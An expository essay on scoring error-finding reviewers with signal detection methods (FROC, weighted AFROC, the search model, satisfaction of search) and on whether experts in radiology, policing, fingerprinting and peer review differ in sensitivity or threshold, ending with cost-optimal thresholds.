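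An ordinary ROC curve always ends in the top right corner, where the reviewer rejects everything, but an FROC curve stops at the reviewer's last observed point. Researchers can't extend it because they don't know how many more false marks the reviewer would have made with a lower threshold. The answer key shows which errors the reviewer left unmarked, but there is no record of the sound passages that the reviewer considered and let pass.

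The area under the observed part of the FROC curve is a bad measure. A perfect reviewer marks every error and nothing else, so the curve is a vertical line and the area is zero. False marks stretch the curve to the right and increase the area. In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty calculated the area for 20 combinations of four readers and five ways of processing the images. This area had almost no relation to the same readers' ordinary AUC (R² = 0.03), and the slope was negative. One reader had an AUC of 0.88 and a FROC area of 0.14, while another had a lower AUC (0.82) and the largest FROC area (0.48).

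Some developers of detection software instead use the partial area under the curve, up to a fixed number of false marks per image. But this area is undefined for any reader who made fewer false marks than that, and a cutoff low enough to include every reader discards much of the data from those who made more.

### The alternative FROC curve

In 1989, Chakraborty published a solution that changes the horizontal axis. The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve plots the LLF against the share of clean reports that have at least one false mark at or above the threshold. Only the highest-rated false mark on each clean report matters, because it is the first that would cause the reviewer to reject the report. Both axes now run from 0 to 1. A straight line joins the last observed point to the top right corner, so every reviewer's curve has a complete area under it.

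The area is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher rating than the worst false mark on a randomly chosen clean report, counting ties as half:

The AFROC area is the average of ψ over every pairing of an error with a clean report.

Here ψ is 1 if the error has a higher rating than the clean report's worst false mark, ½ if the ratings are equal, and 0 if the error has the lower rating. An unmarked error and an unmarked clean report are both treated as having the lowest possible rating, so they tie.

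In this formula a report with ten errors has ten times the influence of a report with one. Chakraborty realized how serious this could be when a researcher asked about bone scans, on which the number of lesions can range from a few to a hundred. The weighted AFROC gives the errors in each flawed report weights that add up to 1, and then averages over the flawed reports:

weighted AFROC area = sum of (weight × ψ) over the same pairings ÷ (number of flawed reports × number of clean reports).

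The weights can be equal, or they can reflect how serious each error is. Chakraborty gives an invented example with four clean cases and five diseased ones, which have nine lesions in total. The reader marks eight lesions, and the AFROC area is 0.85. But the missed lesion carries nine-tenths of its patient's weight, and the weighted area is 0.74. If each patient's lesions were weighted equally, the area would be 0.81, so most of the drop comes from the missed lesion's high weight.

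Many papers call their analysis JAFROC. The "J" stands for jackknife, a method that tests whether differences are statistically significant by recalculating the area with each case left out in turn.

### Two reviewers with the same ROC curve

Suppose two reviewers each read four flawed reports, with two errors apiece, and four clean ones. They mark whatever looks wrong and rate each mark from 1 to 4. A dash means the reviewer made no mark.

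| Report | A: ratings of the two errors | A: false marks | B: ratings of the two errors | B: false marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed 1 | 4, 2 | – | 2, – | 4 |
| Flawed 2 | 4, – | – | 4, – | 1 |
| Flawed 3 | 3, 1 | – | –, – | 3 |
| Flawed 4 | 2, – | – | 1, – | 2 |
| Clean 1 | | – | | – |
| Clean 2 | | – | | – |
| Clean 3 | | 1 | | 1 |
| Clean 4 | | 3 | | 3 |

Researchers usually score a whole report by the highest rating the reviewer gave anywhere in it. For both reviewers, the flawed reports then score 4, 4, 3 and 2, while two of the clean reports have no rating and the other two score 1 and 3. The two ROC curves are therefore identical, with an AUC of 14.5/16, or 0.91. But A's highest-rated mark is on a real error in all four flawed reports, while B's is on a real error in only one.

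To calculate the AFROC area, we compare each error with the four clean reports. An error scores 1 point for each clean report it ranks above and half a point for each tie. An error rated 4 ranks above all four and scores 4 points. An error rated 3 ranks above three and ties with one, for 3.5. A rating of 2 scores 3 points, and a rating of 1 scores 2.5. An unmarked error ties with the two unmarked clean reports and ranks below the other two, for 1 point.

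Reviewer A has two errors rated 4, one rated 3, two rated 2, one rated 1 and two unmarked. That makes 8 + 3.5 + 6 + 2.5 + 2 = 22 points out of 32, which gives an area of 0.69. Reviewer B has one error rated 4, one rated 2, one rated 1 and five unmarked. That makes 4 + 3 + 2.5 + 5 = 14.5 points, which gives an area of 0.45.

Ranking by FROC area puts A and B in the wrong order. The area is 0.125 for A and 0.14 for B because B's six false marks extend the curve three times as far to the right as A's two.

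Every flawed report here has two errors, so equal weights leave the AFROC areas unchanged. But if the errors A missed in the second and fourth reports were serious and each had a weight of 0.9, A's weighted area would fall from 0.69 to 0.56.

A reviewer who marks nothing ties on every comparison and scores 0.5, which is higher than B's 0.45. Chakraborty defends this 0.5 by describing an expert who correctly sees nothing suspicious in the healthy patients, but whose diseased patients have lesions too faint for anyone to see. Such an expert deserves credit for the healthy patients. Someone who marks at random will score much lower than 0.5, and the area can fall as low as 0.

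The defence works for experts who have read the scans. But a reviewer who approves every report without opening it also gets 0.5, and it is hard to accept that this person did better than B, who found three real errors. Readers can see the difference between these reviewers if a study reports the LLF and NLF as well as the AFROC area. Counting all marks, the LLF and NLF are 0.75 and 0.25 for A, 0.375 and 0.75 for B, and both zero for the reviewer who never looked.

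Real readers can score close to 0.5. *Extracolonic findings* (Thorén, Johnsson and colleagues, 2021) had five radiologists look for abnormalities outside the colon in CT scans of 49 patients, at a standard and a very low dose of radiation. One analysis tested whether they could pick out findings that might need follow-up. The area was 0.50 at the standard dose and 0.48 at the low dose, about what a radiologist who marked nothing would get. All five radiologists failed to mark 14 of the 48 such findings in the answer key. The study found no significant difference between the doses on this task, but with scores this low, that is weak evidence that the low dose is good enough.

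### Finding a candidate and judging it

Reviewers can miss an error because they never noticed anything odd, or because they noticed it and decided it was fine. Chakraborty's *The radiological search model* assigns these failures to separate stages, building on work by Calvin Nodine and Harold Kundel on how radiologists look at images. In the first stage, the radiologist takes in the whole image with peripheral vision and picks out candidates, which are places to examine more closely. In the second, the radiologist looks directly at each candidate and decides whether to mark it.

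The model has three parameters besides the threshold. The number of sound places that become candidates varies randomly from case to case around an average of λ (it follows a Poisson distribution). Each real error becomes a candidate with probability ν. Suspicion then follows a normal curve centred on 0 for sound candidates and on μ for real errors, both with a standard deviation of 1, so μ does the same job as d′ but applies only to places that the reader has already picked out. With the threshold at t,

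LLF = ν × Φ(μ − t) and NLF = λ × Φ(−t).

Suppose a reviewer has λ = 1, ν = 0.6 and μ = 2. With the threshold at 1, this reviewer marks 50% of the errors and makes 0.16 false marks per report. With the threshold at 0, the reviewer marks 59% of the errors and makes 0.5 false marks per report. The curve ends where the reviewer marks every candidate, at 60% of the errors and 1 false mark per report. Telling this reviewer to be more suspicious won't uncover the other 40% of the errors, because the reviewer never noticed them, but a checklist that directs attention to neglected places might.

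The search model thus uses the all-or-none account of detection for noticing an error and the graded account for judging it. The model also predicts that a reviewer will find no candidates in some clean reports. When λ is 1, this happens in 37% of clean reports. The reviewer has no reason to reject these, so the observable part of the ROC curve stops at a false-alarm rate of 63%.

The model gives another reason why ratings usually vary more among flawed items than among clean ones. On some flawed items the reader gives the highest rating to a real error, and on others the reader misses the error and gives the highest rating to a sound passage. Mixing these two cases spreads the ratings out, even if both normal curves have the same width.

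Chakraborty adds that the three parameters are not independent. As errors become more obvious, μ rises, readers find more of them, and fewer other places look like possible errors. The sun in a clear sky is easy to find, and nobody mistakes anything else for it, whereas a search for a faint star produces many false sightings. So a reviewer's λ and ν are specific to a particular set of errors and will change if the errors get harder.

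In principle, eye tracking can measure the first stage directly, by recording which places a radiologist looks at closely. To measure the second stage, researchers can give the same radiologist a forced-choice test on pairs of these places, one real lesion and one false candidate. Chakraborty found this test hard to run, because radiologists remember lesions they have already found. Eye tracking also misses anything radiologists notice only with peripheral vision.

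### Should false marks on flawed items count?

The AFROC area leaves out false marks on flawed items. In the example, B made four such marks and A made none, but this had no effect on their scores. A scored better only by marking more of the errors and rating them higher.

*Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software in breast cancer* gives a reason for leaving these marks out. In whole-case scoring, a false mark on a patient with cancer earns credit even though the reader missed the cancer. Leaving the marks out removes that credit but also any penalty, even though a false mark wastes an author's time on a flawed report just as it does on a clean one.

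The original version of the AFROC, now called AFROC1, did count false marks on flawed reports. It compares each error with the worst false mark on every report, flawed or clean. In the example, A's area rises to 50/64, or 0.78, because A made no false marks on the flawed reports, while B's falls to 20/64, or 0.31, which doubles the gap between them.

The drawback of AFROC1 is that it averages comparisons with clean and flawed reports, so if reviewers make false marks at different rates on the two, the score depends on how many of each the study includes. The rates may differ because a wrong figure early in a report can make a correct later figure look inconsistent. Reviewers who have found one error may also stop looking, and so make fewer false marks than they would on a clean report.

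Chakraborty recommends the weighted AFROC when a study has about as many clean cases as diseased ones, and the weighted AFROC1 when clean cases are scarce. Thorén and colleagues used both kinds of analysis in the same study. For simple detection, they counted false marks on all patients, because almost every patient had some abnormality outside the colon, even if harmless, which left too few clean cases. For identifying findings that might need follow-up, more patients counted as clean, so they used false marks from those patients only. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so researchers need to choose one before they see the results and report which they chose.

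### One mark affects the next

Marks on the same report are hard to score because they are not separate decisions. Swensson (1996), *Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects*, extended a model of location ROC to free response, but only under the "stringent requirement" that the reader's ability and threshold both stay the same from one mark to the next on the same image. The AFROC area avoids part of the problem by using only one false mark from each clean report. The errors within a flawed report remain connected, so researchers learn less from 20 errors in ten reports than from 20 errors in 20 reports.

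The best-studied connection is satisfaction of search, in which people who have found one abnormality become more likely to miss another in the same image. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that the effect can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading errors in radiology. It also affects students looking for the letter T among Ls, so it isn't specific to medical images.

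The name comes from the first explanation, proposed in the 1960s, that radiologists are satisfied once they have found something and stop looking. When researchers tested this about 30 years later, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, and still missed more of the second abnormalities. A later study found shorter reading times for images with several abnormalities, but it allowed only 30 seconds per image, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of them.

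Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations. One is that finding a target primes people to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage search with close to 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when the two were identical, though they still missed some. The other is that the first target uses up attention and memory. In support of this, people found more second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they reported it. Adamo and colleagues conclude that each explanation has some support and that none explains all the results.

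The newest evidence favours early stopping as the explanation. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid faint faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had three versions, one with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both. Participants saw only one version of each scene, clicked on any faces they found and rated their confidence. They had to average 30 seconds per picture. Sixty people with no medical training and a smaller group of working radiologists both missed more of the hard faces when an easy one was also present. The effect was largest in people who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face. Looking for faces in a forest differs from looking for tumours, and the time limit may have encouraged people to stop early, but radiologists work under time pressure too.

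Reviewer A missed one of the two errors in the second and fourth reports, but the table can't show whether A stopped too soon or whether those errors were simply hard. To find out, researchers need to measure, as this design does, how often people find the same error when it is the only one. Leaving out this baseline can hide a real difference. *Great expectations* compared two groups whose instructions led them to expect different numbers of targets. The groups found both targets in 56% and 53% of the two-target displays, which was not a significant difference. But when the researchers compared second-target accuracy with each group's accuracy on single targets, the groups did differ.

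### Text, code and agent logs

Most of this method applies directly when a mark is a highlighted phrase, a line of code or a step in an agent's log. The formulas for LLF, NLF and the AFROC area stay the same. The rule for accepting a mark can require it to overlap the error or fall in the same unit, and whoever designs the answer key chooses that unit.

Location alone is weaker evidence that a reviewer found the error in text than in an X-ray. A radiologist who marks a tumour's location has almost certainly seen the tumour, but a reviewer who highlights a sentence with a wrong figure in it may be objecting to the grammar. In studies of documents, reviewers should therefore give a short reason with each mark, and the mark should count as correct only if the reason fits the error. Someone who doesn't know which reviewer made the mark should judge whether it fits.

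Errors in an agent's work also spread to later steps. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 and reports a wrong total at step 40, a reviewer may mark either step. A mark on the total should probably count under Chakraborty's test of whether the mark would lead the next person to the right place, because anyone checking the total would trace the problem back to step 3. The answer key should then list the two steps as one error, so that a single slip isn't counted as several.

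Omissions are harder to score by location, because a test that the agent never ran has no line number. Researchers can give reviewers a separate box for omissions, or use the region-of-interest format and ask for a verdict on each section or file. That format also suits agent logs, which are already divided into steps. However, rating every step of a long log is slow, and it removes the search that reviewers would normally have to do.

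X-rays of the same part of the body are about the same size, whereas agent reports may run from one page to a hundred. A longer report has more sound passages to mistake for errors, so the number of false marks per report partly reflects length. The AFROC area has the same weakness, since the highest rating given to a false mark tends to be higher on a long clean report than on a short one. Researchers can deal with this by giving the flawed and clean reports similar lengths and having every reviewer read the same set.

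The search model carries over less well to written reports. Its first stage relies on peripheral vision to take in a whole X-ray at a glance, which is impossible with a 30-page report. Readers go through text in order, skim some parts and skip others. The distinction between failing to notice an error and noticing it but letting it pass still applies, but the assumption that candidates arise independently across the image probably doesn't hold for text.

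A reviewer who finds a serious error can sensibly stop reading if one such error is enough to send the report back. But if the author will correct only the errors that the reviewer lists, every missed one stays in. The instructions should tell reviewers which situation applies, because stopping early lowers a reviewer's AFROC area even when stopping was the right thing to do.

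## Do experts see more errors, or do they set a different threshold?

In a study published in 2004, researchers used cancer records to find out which women had breast cancer within a year of a screening mammogram. The study covered 469,512 mammograms, read by 124 radiologists between 1996 and 2001, and 2,402 cancers. Radiologists with more years of experience caught a smaller share of the cancers but also raised fewer false alarms. Radiologists who read more mammograms each year did the opposite. Those who read over 2,000 had 1.89 times the odds of catching a cancer, but 0.76 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman, compared with those who read 1,000 or fewer.

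Radiologists who read more mammograms each year had higher hit rates but also more false alarms, while those with longer careers had lower hit rates and fewer false alarms. Reporting only hit rates would therefore have made high volume look helpful and long experience look harmful, and reporting only false alarms would have suggested the opposite. The researchers also ran an ROC analysis on the radiologists' full range of ratings, adjusting for factors that affect the threshold, and found no link between accuracy and either years of experience (p = 0.34) or annual volume (p = 0.94). They concluded that requiring radiologists to read more mammograms was unlikely to improve performance overall.

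The result for reading volume is less certain than that conclusion suggests. A change of threshold alone should raise the odds of a hit by about the same factor as it lowers the odds of a correct rejection, so the two odds ratios should multiply to about 1. The product is 1.09 for radiologists who read 1,001 to 2,000 mammograms a year, but 1.44 for the busiest group, which could reflect a modest gain in ability. But both odds ratios have wide margins of error, and the ROC analysis is the better test because it uses all the ratings.

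### An advantage that the hit rate hides

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), 28 radiologists in Spain read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Twenty-one of the radiologists read mammograms routinely, while the other seven did so rarely or were still in training. The hit rate was 85% for the routine readers and 84% for the others, so a study that counted only the cancers caught would have found no benefit from routine practice. But the routine readers raised false alarms on 34% of the healthy women, compared with 44% for the others.

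The first two rows of the table compare these groups. The other rows divide the 21 routine readers by age and by how much of their working time they spent on breast radiology.

| Radiologists | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine readers | 85% | 34% | 1.44 | −0.31 |
| Non-routine readers | 84% | 44% | 1.17 | −0.42 |
| Aged over 45 | 81% | 32% | 1.35 | −0.21 |
| Aged under 45 | 90% | 42% | 1.48 | −0.54 |
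| Over 25% of time on breast radiology | 86% | 35% | 1.47 | −0.35 |
| Under 25% of time on breast radiology | 78% | 30% | 1.30 | −0.12 |

The routine readers were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. According to the equal-variance model, if the non-routine readers had been strict enough to raise false alarms on only 34% of healthy women, they would have caught about 77% of the cancers instead of 84%. The ranking doesn't depend on that model, because the routine readers had slightly more hits and fewer false alarms.

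The paper also gives an AUC of 70.3 for the routine readers and 75.2 for the others, which would reverse this result. The two figures have almost certainly been swapped, because each lies outside its own confidence interval and inside the other group's. The hit and false-alarm rates confirm this, since the area under straight lines drawn through each group's single operating point is 75.4 for the routine readers and 70.4 for the others.

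Among the routine readers, older and younger radiologists differed mainly in threshold. The older radiologists caught fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as the long-serving radiologists did in the 2004 study. After adjustment for the other factors, the odds ratio for overall accuracy between the two age groups was 1.00. The small differences in d′ in the lower rows are not good evidence of differences in ability, because d′ changes with the threshold here, as it did for the baggage screeners. For all 28 radiologists together, d′ is 1.73 when only the most suspicious rating counts as a rejection and 1.35 at the threshold for calling a woman back.

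The choice of mammograms may explain why routine and non-routine readers had such similar hit rates. The screening programme had caught 28 of the 30 cancers the first time, so there were few hard cancers on which the routine readers could do better. The mammograms of healthy women were a much harder test, because the programme had wrongly called back 60 of the 170 women, over a third.

### Why studies of radiologists disagree

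Researchers disagree about whether reading more mammograms makes radiologists better at reading them. Molins and colleagues cite two teams, led by Esserman and by Smith-Bindman, that concluded higher annual volume would improve the quality of readings, and a third, led by Beam, that found volume was not important. They also cite a US Institute of Medicine literature review that could not show a clear relationship between volume alone and accuracy.

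One reason the results differ is that the studies define "high volume" differently. The 2004 study defined it as more than 2,000 mammograms a year, while Molins and colleagues used a cutoff of 5,000 and found no difference between routine readers above and below it. But the least busy of those readers read 1,890 a year, so almost all of them would have counted as high-volume in the 2004 study. If the benefit of practice comes mostly from the first thousand or two, a comparison that starts at that level will miss it. This would also fit the advantage of routine readers over people who rarely read mammograms.

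Volume, years of service, age and share of working time are also distinct measures of experience, and they can have opposite associations with a reviewer's threshold. In the 2004 study, more years of experience were associated with a stricter threshold and higher volume with a laxer one. Anyone who combined the two into a single measure of "experience" might have found no effect on either hits or false alarms.

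Clinical records and test sets have different weaknesses. Clinical records show how radiologists behave at work, but cancer is so rare in screening that the 124 radiologists averaged only 19 cancer cases each, too few to measure one person's hit rate well. Each radiologist also saw different women, so researchers have to adjust for differences between patients. In a test set, everyone reads the same cases and researchers can include many more cancers. But the results depend on which cases the researchers choose, and radiologists who know that the set contains extra cancers may not use their usual threshold.

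The choice of readers can also affect the comparison. Radiologists who have read mammograms for 20 years stayed in the job and trained at a different time from their younger colleagues, and either fact could produce a difference unrelated to practice. Some groups are also very small. Molins and colleagues found that radiologists who learned what happened to the women they had called back raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in hits. Feedback is a plausible way to gain real skill, but 18 of the 21 routine readers received it, so the finding rests on a comparison with the other three.

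*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 readers on 30 mammograms, ten of which showed cancer. Those who read 101 to 200 cases a week caught 69% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 41% of the other mammograms. Those who read 20 or fewer caught 59% and raised false alarms on 25%. Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. These rates correspond to a d′ of 0.71 for the busier readers and 0.89 for the others, so the busier readers were more willing to call a woman back but showed no sign of greater ability. The 2004 study found the same pattern for reading volume, but this study adds only weak support because it included just ten cancers.

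In the same pilot study, radiologists with up to ten years of experience caught 72% of the cancers, while trainees caught 53%. This was the only significant difference between the experience groups. Their AUCs did not differ significantly, nor did their JAFROC scores, which also account for where readers marked the cancer. The radiologists may well have been more skilled than the six trainees, but their higher hit rate alone doesn't establish that.

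### Police officers judging suspects

In police work, training and experience seem to change the threshold without improving ability. In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) had 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 untrained students, and 20 students trained in interrogation techniques each judge videos of eight suspects denying a crime. Four of the eight were guilty. Training and experience both made people more likely to judge that a suspect was lying, but neither made them better at telling lies from truth. The investigators were also more confident than the students.

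In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) tested whether police are biased toward seeing lies or toward seeing guilt. They recorded prison inmates confessing to crimes they had committed and to crimes they had not. Sixty-one students and 57 investigators watched or listened to ten confessions, five true and five false. Confessions can distinguish the two biases because someone who expects lies should disbelieve them, while someone who expects guilt should believe them.

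In a study where investigators and students judged confessions, a hit means accepting a true confession and a false alarm means accepting a false one. The two groups had nearly the same hit rate (64% for investigators and 63% for students), but investigators accepted 67% of the false confessions and students only 46%. These averages give a d′ of −0.09 for investigators and 0.43 for students, and a c of −0.40 and −0.12. The investigators were therefore more inclined to believe confessions and worse at telling true ones from false ones. Their d′ is slightly below zero because they accepted false confessions a little more often than true ones, but their overall accuracy of 48% was close to what guessing would produce.

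Among the investigators, more years in the job went with poorer discrimination (r = −0.35) and a stronger leaning towards guilt. Special training in detecting deception went with more false alarms, but not with a significant difference in discrimination. These are correlations among 57 people, so they don't show that the job or the training caused the differences. Kassin and colleagues suggest that training could have contributed, because police manuals recommend looking for cues such as averted eyes and slouching, which research has not found to be reliable signs of lying. Consistent with this, both groups judged the confessions better from sound alone than from video.

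Investigators may have been at a disadvantage because false confessions are much rarer in police work than in the experiment. Kassin and colleagues therefore showed the videos to 20 new investigators and 21 new students and told them that exactly half the confessions were true. These investigators accepted about half the confessions, and their false-alarm rate was 53%, compared with 74% for the investigators who had not been told this. Even with the bias removed, they were right only 48.5% of the time, against 53.8% for the students, a difference that was not significant. The investigators were still more confident than the students, at 7.0 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale, so confidence would have been a poor guide for choosing between them.

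### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners decide whether prints from a crime scene and a suspect came from the same finger. In 2011, Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy tested examiners from Australian police agencies against novices. The researchers created matching pairs from known sources and searched a national database for very similar prints that came from different people. Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014), in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans*, report that the examiners were far more accurate than the novices. The examiners also leaned towards caution, making more errors that could let a guilty person go than errors that could incriminate an innocent one.

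*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) includes the full counts from a similar experiment, which matched 44 examiners with 44 novices of the same age, gender and education. Each examiner saw the same 24 difficult pairs of prints as the matched novice, half from the same finger and half from different fingers. A hit means correctly saying that two prints match.

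| Participants | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 77% | 12% | 1.92 | +0.22 |
| Novices | 70% | 52% | 0.48 | −0.29 |

The hit rates differ by only seven percentage points, but the examiners' d′ is four times the novices'. The equal-variance model predicts that if the novices had been strict enough to limit false alarms to 12% of the non-matching pairs, they would have recognized only 24% of the matches. The examiners were therefore both more cautious and much better at telling matches from non-matches. The test does not show how accurate the examiners are at work, since they had limited time and none of their usual tools.

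Examiners' advantage over novices lies mainly in recognizing that two similar prints do not match. Thompson and colleagues report that it persisted when experimenters added visual noise or showed the prints for only two seconds. It disappeared in a test of long-term memory, where both groups did about as well as chance at recognizing prints they had studied a few minutes earlier.

A follow-up experiment with genuine crime-scene prints included two groups of trainees. New trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matches from similar non-matches, but they were more reluctant to declare a match. Trainees with an average of three and a half years' experience were about as accurate as qualified examiners with an average of 17.5 years. This suggests that trainees become more cautious first and more accurate over the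 next few years, and that further experience adds little. But the experiment compared different people at each stage, so the more experienced groups may have been more accurate because less able trainees had left. The source of the crime-scene prints was also less certain than in the original experiment.

Expertise can also be narrow. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners and novices compared pairs of prints, and one print contained an image of a gorilla. The examiners were better at matching prints. They made no false alarms and missed 14.2% of matching pairs, while the novices had a false alarm rate of 24.6% and missed 34.2% of matching pairs. Yet the examiners were less likely to notice the gorilla, even though they spent an average of 108 seconds on that pair and the novices spent 55. An expert reviewer may likewise be better than a novice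 at finding familiar errors but no better, or even worse, at finding unfamiliar ones.

Fingerprint examiners and police investigators both have long careers and specialized training, so the amount of experience can't explain why only the examiners excel. A likelier explanation is that two fingerprints contain enough information to tell whether they match, and examiners can learn to use it. A suspect's demeanour may contain very little information about whether the suspect is lying, in which case practice would do little to improve investigators' judgments.

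### Does training improve ability or only raise suspicion?

To test whether training helps peer reviewers catch errors in scientific papers, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, and counted how many planted errors they reported. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives the number of reviewers as 607. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes openness in scientific publishing, both trained groups caught significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

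The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the papers. This might be because they found more real errors, or because the training made them quicker to object to anything. The number of planted errors they caught isn't enough to tell which.

Reviews of the wider literature have the same problem. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers four trials of training and reports no effect on review quality. Only one of the four recorded how often reviewers recommended rejection.

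Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) counted false alarms in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They recruited 119 people who had never reviewed a report of a randomized trial. Each completed an online training module and then checked one manuscript with a tool that listed the information the report should contain. The tasks included spotting incomplete reporting and spotting a switched outcome, where the main result in the paper is not the one that the trial's researchers had registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared the results with the comments that journals' reviewers had made on the same manuscripts.

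| Task | Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Novices with the tool | 86% | 39% | 1.36 | −0.40 |
| Incomplete reporting | Journal reviewers | 20% | 23% | −0.10 | +0.79 |
| Switched outcome | Novices with the tool | 61% | 23% | 1.02 | +0.23 |
| Switched outcome | Journal reviewers | 11% | 2% | 0.83 | +1.64 |

The novices' hit rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than the journal reviewers' for both incomplete reporting and switched outcomes. On incomplete reporting, the novices were much better at telling complete from incomplete reports, and they were also more willing to object. On switched outcomes, most of the gap comes from the threshold, since the journal reviewers hardly ever reported a switch but their d′ was not far below the novices'. This comparison of d′ is rough because few manuscripts contained a switch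 and the confidence interval for the journal reviewers' hit rate runs from 3% to 26%.

The journal reviewers' figures don't measure their ability in the usual sense either, because nobody had asked them for a verdict on each item and the researchers treated silence as acceptance. A reviewer who noticed a missing detail but thought it trivial would count as having missed it. The tool made the novices more likely to object, since under its rules an item was incomplete if any listed detail was missing. The experts who made the answer key objected only if the gap was a real barrier to using the results. Some of the novices' false alarms may therefore have been correct observations about unimportant gaps.

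Training seems to somewhat improve people's ability to tell lies from truths. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and accuracy on truths by only 0.06. If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have become less accurate on truths.

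### Training analysts to recognize AI-generated images

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and threshold directly. They had 32 US government intelligence analysts judge whether 40 images were real photographs or AI-generated, attend a 30-minute session on the typical flaws of AI-generated images, and then judge 40 more. Earlier studies had suggested that training could increase false alarms. In one that Kamali and colleagues cite, training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5.

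After the session, the analysts were better at telling AI-generated images from the others, with d′ 0.36 higher (p = 0.003). Their threshold, c, was 0.12 lower, a slight shift towards calling images AI-generated, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

Kamali and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that the gain came mainly from real images, on which they report a 14-point rise in accuracy. Half the analysts saw one set of images (A) before training and the other (B) afterwards, while the rest saw them in the opposite order. The reported rise is a regression term that subtracts the two groups' total accuracy on set B from their total on set A. Each total includes one group before training and one group after it, so the effect of training cancels out, leaving the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The headline 9-point gain in overall accuracy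 has the same flaw.

The published coefficients imply that, after training, the groups' average hit rate on AI-generated images rose from about 78% to 86%, and their average false-alarm rate on real images fell from about 36% to 33%. Overall accuracy rose by 5 or 6 percentage points. These rates fit the reported changes in d′ and c, which average over both orders and so avoid the problem. The analysts improved mostly by catching more AI-generated images, and they did not become more suspicious of real ones.

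c can fall even when false alarms do not rise, because the midpoint from which it is measured moves when d′ changes. A reviewer whose d′ rises by 0.36 while the false-alarm rate stays the same will show a fall in c of 0.18, half the rise in d′. Whenever two groups differ in d′, a difference in c does not by itself mean that one is more suspicious of clean work, so the false-alarm rates need reporting too.

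All the analysts received the training, so practice on the first 40 images may account for part of the gain. Five of the test images also appeared in the training session. The second test came immediately after the training, so the study can't show whether the benefit lasted. This matters because the peer reviewers' improvement had faded after six months.

### Choosing reviewers

If experts have a higher d′ and a similar threshold, they will catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms. Whether the improvement is worth their fee may depend on how much experience reviewers need. The fingerprint results suggest that an employer could get nearly full accuracy from people with three or four years in the job.

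If experts differ from other reviewers only in their threshold, telling the other reviewers to be stricter or more lenient might achieve the same result as paying more for experts. The employer should decide how many false alarms are acceptable and then ask whichever reviewers are cheaper or faster to work to that standard.

When reviewers differ in both sensitivity and threshold, the more sensitive reviewer can have the lower hit rate. Suppose an expert has a d′ of 2 and a c of +1, and a novice has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. The expert catches 50% of errors with false alarms on 2% of clean reports, and the novice catches 84% with false alarms on 50%. A test that counted only errors caught would favour the novice. At a neutral threshold, however, the expert would also catch 84%, with false alarms on only 16%. An employer should therefore choose the expert and ask them to flag errors more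 readily.

If experts and other reviewers differ in neither sensitivity nor threshold, the employer can choose between them on cost or speed, provided the test could have detected a difference. A test with only a handful of reviewers or a few easy errors will often miss large differences in ability. The test also has to include the kinds of error that matter in the job, since an expert's advantage on familiar errors may not extend to new ones.

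## What moves a reviewer's threshold, and where should it sit?

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If errors are rare, most objections will be mistaken unless the reviewer is strict. If a missed error does great harm, the reviewer should accept many mistaken objections to catch one more error. People become stricter as errors become rarer, but they don't necessarily reach the best threshold.

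### The cheapest threshold

Let p be the prevalence, the share of reports that are flawed. The average cost of the reviewer's mistakes, per report, is

expected cost = p × (1 − hit rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

Each cost is how much worse the wrong verdict is than the right one. For a miss, that is the harm the error does later, minus what it would have taken to fix it now. For a false alarm, it is mainly the time an author spends answering a mistaken complaint.

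Raising the threshold slightly lets a few more flawed reports through and spares a few more clean ones. The numbers depend on the height of each hump at the threshold. Expected cost is lowest where the two effects cancel out:

p × cost of a miss × height of flawed hump = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm × height of clean hump.

For two normal curves of equal width, the height of the flawed hump divided by the height of the clean one is exp(d′ × c). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

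c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]/d′.

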